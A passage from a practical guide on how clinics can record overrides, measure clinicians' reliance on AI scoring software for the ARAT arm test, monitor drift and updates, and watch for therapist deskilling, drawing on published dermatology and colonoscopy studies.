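Therapists who give the ARAT in person and score it before looking at the software's output stay in practice with almost no extra work. A clinic that scores from recordings has to plan for that practice. If it handles 1,000 recordings a year and therapists score a random tenth by hand, at 2.5 minutes each, the work takes about four hours a year. The clinic should mix these recordings in with the difficult ones. It also has to check whether therapists' skills are fading despite the practice.

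Hard cases also take longer to read. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest. At those speeds, removing the 59% of examinations tagged normal would save only 46% of the reading time. Cutting staff hours by 59% would therefore leave too little time for the patients who need the most care.

### A record for overrides and deferrals

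The clinic needs a short record each time a therapist overrules the software or the software passes a case to a therapist. The template below borrows from the systems above and contains an invented example. BoneXpert gives different reasons for rejecting an image, which helps staff because they can correct an over-sharpened image but not an abnormal hand. PRAIM counted separately how often an alert was triggered, shown and accepted.

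| Field | What to enter | Completed example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Patient, task, date and software version | Patient 0417, grasp, small block, 3 November 2026, version 2.1 |
| Clinician's first score | The score before seeing the software's, with a reason | 2, took 8 seconds, hand shook throughout |
| Software's output | Score and confidence, or "refused" | 1, 96% confidence |
| Who raised the doubt | Software or clinician | Clinician |
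| Reason | Recording fault, untested kind of patient, border score, contradicts examination, or different scoring definition | Untested kind of patient: a tremor that the referral letter did not mention |
| Check | What the clinician looked at | Side view shows the patient kept hold of the block and placed it on the shelf |
| Second clinician | Score given without seeing the others, or "not needed" | 2 |
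| Final result | Score, range or "not scored" | 2 |
| Software's score | In the patient's record, or audit file only | Audit file only |
| Effect | Any change to the total or to treatment | Therapist scored all 19 tasks by hand, total 38 |
| Follow-up | What happens next, and who does it | Doctor to examine the tremor. Lead therapist to add the recording to the local test |

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement in every case, even when the software agrees. For an ordinary lift, the first three fields are enough.

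Counting the "who raised the doubt" field separately shows how many problems the confidence threshold caught. If clinicians raised the doubt in 24 of 30 entries, the threshold caught only six. A slightly higher threshold would not have caught the tremor case, which the AI scored with 96% confidence, so the clinic would do better to add tremor to the list of conditions that therapists score by hand.

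## Measuring reliance and keeping it under review

The override record leaves out wrong scores that nobody doubted. To measure reliance properly, a clinic needs the therapist's first score, the software's score, the final score and the correct score for each case. A panel can supply the correct score later.

### Four measures from 100 decisions

In this invented example, a therapist scores 100 lifts, each with a correct score of 2 or 3. The therapist writes down a score for each lift, looks at the software's score, and then chooses a final one.

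| First score | Software's score | Final score | Lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

Over-reliance and under-reliance compare the final score with the software's:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = (2 + 5) / 15 = 47%

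under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice = 9 / 85 = 11%

Two newer measures also use the first score. Raees and Papangelis trace them to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often right advice corrects a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance is how often a right first answer survives wrong advice:

relative AI reliance = 6 / (6 + 9) = 40%

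relative self-reliance = 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%

The over-reliance figure of 47% overstates the harm done by the software, because on five of the seven lifts it counts, the therapist had already given the same wrong score. After seeing the software's scores, the therapist changed only two right scores to wrong ones and corrected six wrong ones, so the number of right scores rose from 80 to 84.

The therapist's final score matches the software's on 83 lifts. That figure says little about the software's effect, because 75 of the scores already matched before the therapist saw it. Other people using the same software on the same lifts could get very different results:

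| How the therapist uses the software | Final scores that match it | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| As in the example | 83 | 40% | 80% | 84 |
| Changes as many scores, but mostly the wrong ones | 83 | 7% | 30% | 74 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 100% | 0% | 85 |
| Changes only the scores that need it | 90 | 100% | 100% | 95 |

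Two of these therapists agree with the software equally often, yet one judges ten more lifts correctly. The therapist who uses the software best agrees with it less often than the one who accepts all its scores.

The relative measures need a lot of data because they count only the cases where the therapist and the software disagreed. With 6 corrections out of 15, the true relative AI reliance could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. To measure it to within 10 percentage points, the clinic would need about 92 such cases, which would take roughly 600 lifts to collect.

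### The dermatologists who kept their first answer

Experienced clinicians reject a lot of good AI advice, although experiments with planted errors have made over-reliance the better-known problem. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, recruited mostly through the German professional association. Each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating and could then change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its ratings were wrong.

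The paper counts every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, which is enough to calculate all four measures.

| Measure | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 625 of 1,115 | 56% |
| Under-reliance | 1,251 of 4,237 | 30% |
| Relative AI reliance | 139 of 1,384 | 10% |
| Relative self-reliance | 487 of 569 | 86% |

Here too, most of the apparent over-reliance came from cases in which the dermatologist and the AI were both wrong from the start. Dermatologists abandoned a right answer because of the AI's advice 82 times, and kept a wrong answer despite right advice 1,245 times. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had accepted every AI rating.

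The scoring rule makes the dermatologists look a little more stubborn than they were. Any rating from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 50 on a malignant lesion had taken the advice seriously but got no credit for it. The rule can't explain most of the result, though, because on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating.

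More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and were less likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. The reduction in reliance due to lower trust was small, at about one percentage point of relative AI reliance for every ten years of experience. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained no more accuracy from the AI than the others.

A general tendency to trust technology had the opposite effect. Each extra point on a five-point scale of this tendency raised relative AI reliance by 2.5 percentage points and lowered relative self-reliance by 3, through its effect on trust in the AI. Enjoying technology and feeling in control of it made no significant difference, so a clinic shouldn't assume that the staff who most enjoy technology will use an AI tool best.

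The paper reports that trust in the AI explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance, but its test statistics imply about 6%. The reported figure appears to be the correlation, which should have been squared. The lower figure is another reason not to judge reliance by a trust questionnaire.

### Four more studies and a single score

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, applied similar measures to four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and decided again. The AI was right 70% to 80% of the time. The paper gives totals of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but its figures for the individual studies add up to 314 clinicians and about 14,000 decisions. About 12,000 of the decisions come from endoscopy, so the combined averages mostly describe endoscopy.

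| | Endoscopy | Spinal X-rays | ECGs | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Decisions changed after the advice | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The X-ray and MRI readers matched the AI almost equally often, but the X-ray readers changed their minds four times as often. The X-ray study had only 84 decisions, so its other figures are rough.

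Self-anchoring bias compares how often clinicians keep a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they correct it:

self-anchoring bias = odds of keeping the wrong answer / odds of correcting it

The odds of each event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't, out of all decisions. For the 100 lifts, the ratio of the two odds is (9 / 91) / (6 / 94) = 1.5. Automation bias is the same ratio for right answers that were followed by wrong advice, which is (2 / 98) / (8 / 92) = 0.23. A value above 1 means the bad outcome was the more common of the two. By the same formula, the dermatologists' self-anchoring bias was about 11, higher than in any of these four studies.

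*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) analysed largely the same studies and concluded that clinicians' failure to use good advice is a bigger barrier than automation bias. When the AI contradicted them, clinicians kept their first answer 72% of the time. The advice still raised their accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points (2 in the paper's abstract).

The harm from rejecting advice depends on how good the advice is. The MRI readers were right 79% of the time on their own and their AI was right 80% of the time, so they had no strong reason to prefer its answers to theirs. The dermatologists had much more to gain from their AI's advice. All these experiments also required clinicians to commit to an answer first, which may have made them more inclined to defend it. A clinic that asks therapists to score first should therefore watch for under-reliance as well.

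Cabitza and colleagues propose a single measure called Appropriate Reliance:

Appropriate Reliance = (wrong first answers put right + right first answers kept despite wrong advice + shared right answers held with more confidence + shared wrong answers held with less confidence) / all decisions

The average across the studies was 28%. The team calls a score below 20% insufficient, 20% to 30% poor and 60% or more excellent.

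Changes in confidence can affect the result more than the decisions do. The therapist who changed only the scores that needed it got 95 of 100 lifts right. That therapist corrected 15 scores and kept 10 against wrong advice, which gives 25%, or "poor". If the software's agreement also made the therapist more confident on 35 of the 70 lifts that both got right at first, the same decisions would give 60%, or "excellent". A therapist who was already certain could never get the higher grade, because their confidence could not rise.

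The two papers also give different figures for Appropriate Reliance from the same ECG study data, 17% in one and 52% in the other. A gap of about this size would result if one paper had counted half of the cases where the reader and the AI agreed from the start and the other had counted none. A clinic would do better to report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately, with the number of cases each is based on.

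### What these measures leave out

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the field pays too much attention to measures of reliance. They point out that clinicians rarely face a simple choice between accepting and rejecting advice. Clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, or follow none of it but still order a test because of it. Experiments also tend to give the AI an artificial role. Advice that persuades doctors in a study is useless in a hospital if it arrives after they have placed the order.

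They add that the AI's task is often only part of what the clinician is trying to do, and that a tool can be useful in ways its designers did not plan. For example, clinicians may use an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague or discuss it with a patient. A study that only counts accepted recommendations would miss these uses.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the dermatologists' 10% to other settings, since they saw pictures without a patient's history and could not examine anyone or take a biopsy. The objection is weaker when a clinic measures its own ARAT scoring, because the therapist and the software do the same task and the therapist has to enter one score. If a doubtful 3 prompts the therapist to repeat the lift, the final score will reflect the repeat.

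Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but to consider it in the context of the clinician's wider work and to measure whether clinicians meet their own goals as well. For the ARAT, this could mean recording how long scoring takes and whether patients get the right exercises. A tool that corrects few scores might be worth having if it saves each therapist an hour a week. But the clinic would still need to measure reliance, because therapists could be saving that time by accepting wrong scores, which would not benefit patients.

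### Double-scoring a random sample

After adoption, the clinic can get the correct scores from blind double-scoring. It picks recordings at random, including ones on which the therapist and the software agreed. Two other clinicians and a panel score them as in the local test, without seeing any earlier score. The clinic can then calculate all four measures and the software's current accuracy.

A clinic with 200 stroke patients a year could sample one lift from each, giving 100 every six months. Scoring each lift twice, at 2.5 minutes per score, would take about eight hours every six months, or 20 minutes a week. The clinic should decide beforehand how many errors would trigger an investigation. For example, if the error rate was 6% when the clinic tested the software, it could investigate when the software gets 11 or more of the 100 wrong.

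| True error rate now | Chance of an investigation after one sample | After two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, as before | 4% | 7% |
| 12%, twice as high | 67% | 89% |

The error rate could double without anyone noticing for a year, so the clinic also needs signals that arrive sooner, even if they are harder to interpret.

### What an override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of the software's scores that clinicians change. It takes almost no effort to collect, but it counts good and bad decisions together. In the example of 100 lifts, the therapist overrode 17 scores, of which 8 had been wrong and 9 had been right.

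Suppose that a year later the software gets 25 lifts wrong instead of 15, and the therapist again rejects 8 wrong scores and 9 right ones. The override rate is still 17%, but the number of wrong scores the therapist accepts has risen from 7 to 17. The rate makes more sense next to the software's accuracy in the blind sample:

| Override rate | Software's accuracy | Likely explanation | What to do |
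|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | Clinicians have noticed a real decline | Find the cause and limit the tool's use |
| Rising | Steady | Clinicians have become more sceptical, or have changed how they define a 2 | Check a sample of overrides |
| Steady | Falling | Nobody has noticed the decline | Warn staff and limit the tool's use |
| Falling | Steady | Clinicians are checking less, or have stopped rejecting right scores | See whether over-reliance has risen |
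| Falling | Rising | The tool has improved, or the patients are easier to score | Compare results for similar patients |

A falling rate may also mean that overriding has become more trouble, for example because a new screen asks for a written reason.

Override rates for individual clinicians are imprecise. Someone who overrides 4 of 40 scores has a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. Rates can also differ because clinicians see different patients. Ranking staff by override rate will encourage them to aim for a number, so it is better for a manager to treat a very high or low rate as a reason to watch some recordings with the clinician. Differences between groups of patients can be more informative. If therapists override 8% of scores in general but 40% for patients with a tremor, the tool probably should not score those patients.

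The clinic should check the override rate again after staff see the software make a serious mistake. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a 2026 synthesis of earlier studies, found that people who report less trust in a system after an error do not consistently rely on it less. The evidence is thin, because few of the studies measured reliance after a system's performance got worse. Still, a therapist who complains about the software after an error may keep accepting its scores as often as before.

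### Drift and software updates

Drift is a change in patients, recordings or clinical practice that makes a tool less accurate than it was when the clinic tested it. Some checks need no right answers, so the clinic can run them every month:

| What to track | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of scores at each grade | Different patients, a moved camera or altered software |
| Average confidence and share of cases deferred | Recordings that are less like the training data |
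| File format, resolution and frame rate | A technical fault like the one in the Toronto silent trial |
| Patients' age and severity | More patients outside the tested range |

None of these changes proves that the tool has become less accurate. If the share of 3s rises from 20% to 35%, the clinic may be seeing people with milder strokes. A quick look at 20 of the new 3s would help show whether the tool or the mix of patients has changed.

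The clinic can also keep 50 old recordings and run them through the software each month. Most scoring software gives the same output for the same file, so a different score suggests the supplier has changed something. This test cannot detect a change in the patients, because the recordings stay the same.

Therapists' scoring may also drift gradually towards the software's if they see its scores every day. Agreement in the blind sample would then rise, and the software would appear to have improved. To check for this, the clinic can give therapists, without telling them, some recordings that a panel scored before the software arrived. If therapists now give more 3s than the panel did to the same videos, their standard has changed.

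The clinic should measure a new baseline after a software update, even if the supplier reports higher accuracy. It should run the old and new versions on the same test recordings and look at every score that changed. Suppose the old version gets 94 of 100 right and the new one gets 95. The new version may have fixed five errors and introduced four. If all four new errors are scores of 3 given to patients who leaned, therapists who learned to watch for the old version's mistakes may miss them. The clinic should also restart its override rates and error counts from zero, because figures that combine the two versions would not accurately describe either one.

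### Whether clinicians lose skill

A tool can also change how well clinicians work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using software in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. After that, whether the software was on for a colonoscopy depended on the date. The team compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

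The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association between the software's introduction and lower detection remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

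The study was observational, so another change that winter could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may have missed more. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, which suggests that any extra growths they missed were mostly less serious. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

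Later evidence is more reassuring but does not settle the question. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it and after the team removed it. The team counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

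| | Before | With the software | After its removal | Odds ratio, after versus before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. But the lower limit for the experienced doctors, 0.76, would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. For the less experienced group, ordinary learning over the months of the study could have hidden a loss of skill.

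The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software did not decline, although learning over time could again have affected the result. The Polish situation is closer to that of a clinic that plans to keep its tool, since the clinic's staff will have to work without it whenever it fails.

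A loss of skill could also make AI look better than it is. In their reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and colleagues note that doctors in the comparison groups of AI trials may do worse because they use AI at other times. The measured benefit of the software would then include making up for a loss of skill it had caused. They describe their own study as a source of hypotheses and call for better trials.

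Van de Sande and colleagues argue that some change in skills is acceptable when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, because clinicians can then concentrate on other parts. They recommend that hospitals separately audit performance with and without AI and schedule regular work with the AI switched off.

An ARAT clinic that records therapists' first scores can audit them separately by comparing them with the panel's scores in each blind sample. If the share of correct first scores falls from 90% to 84% while the share of correct final scores stays at 92%, the software is masking a decline in therapists' own scoring that will affect patients when the cameras break down. First scores may still overstate the skill of therapists who expect the software to catch their mistakes, so some sessions should take place with it switched off.
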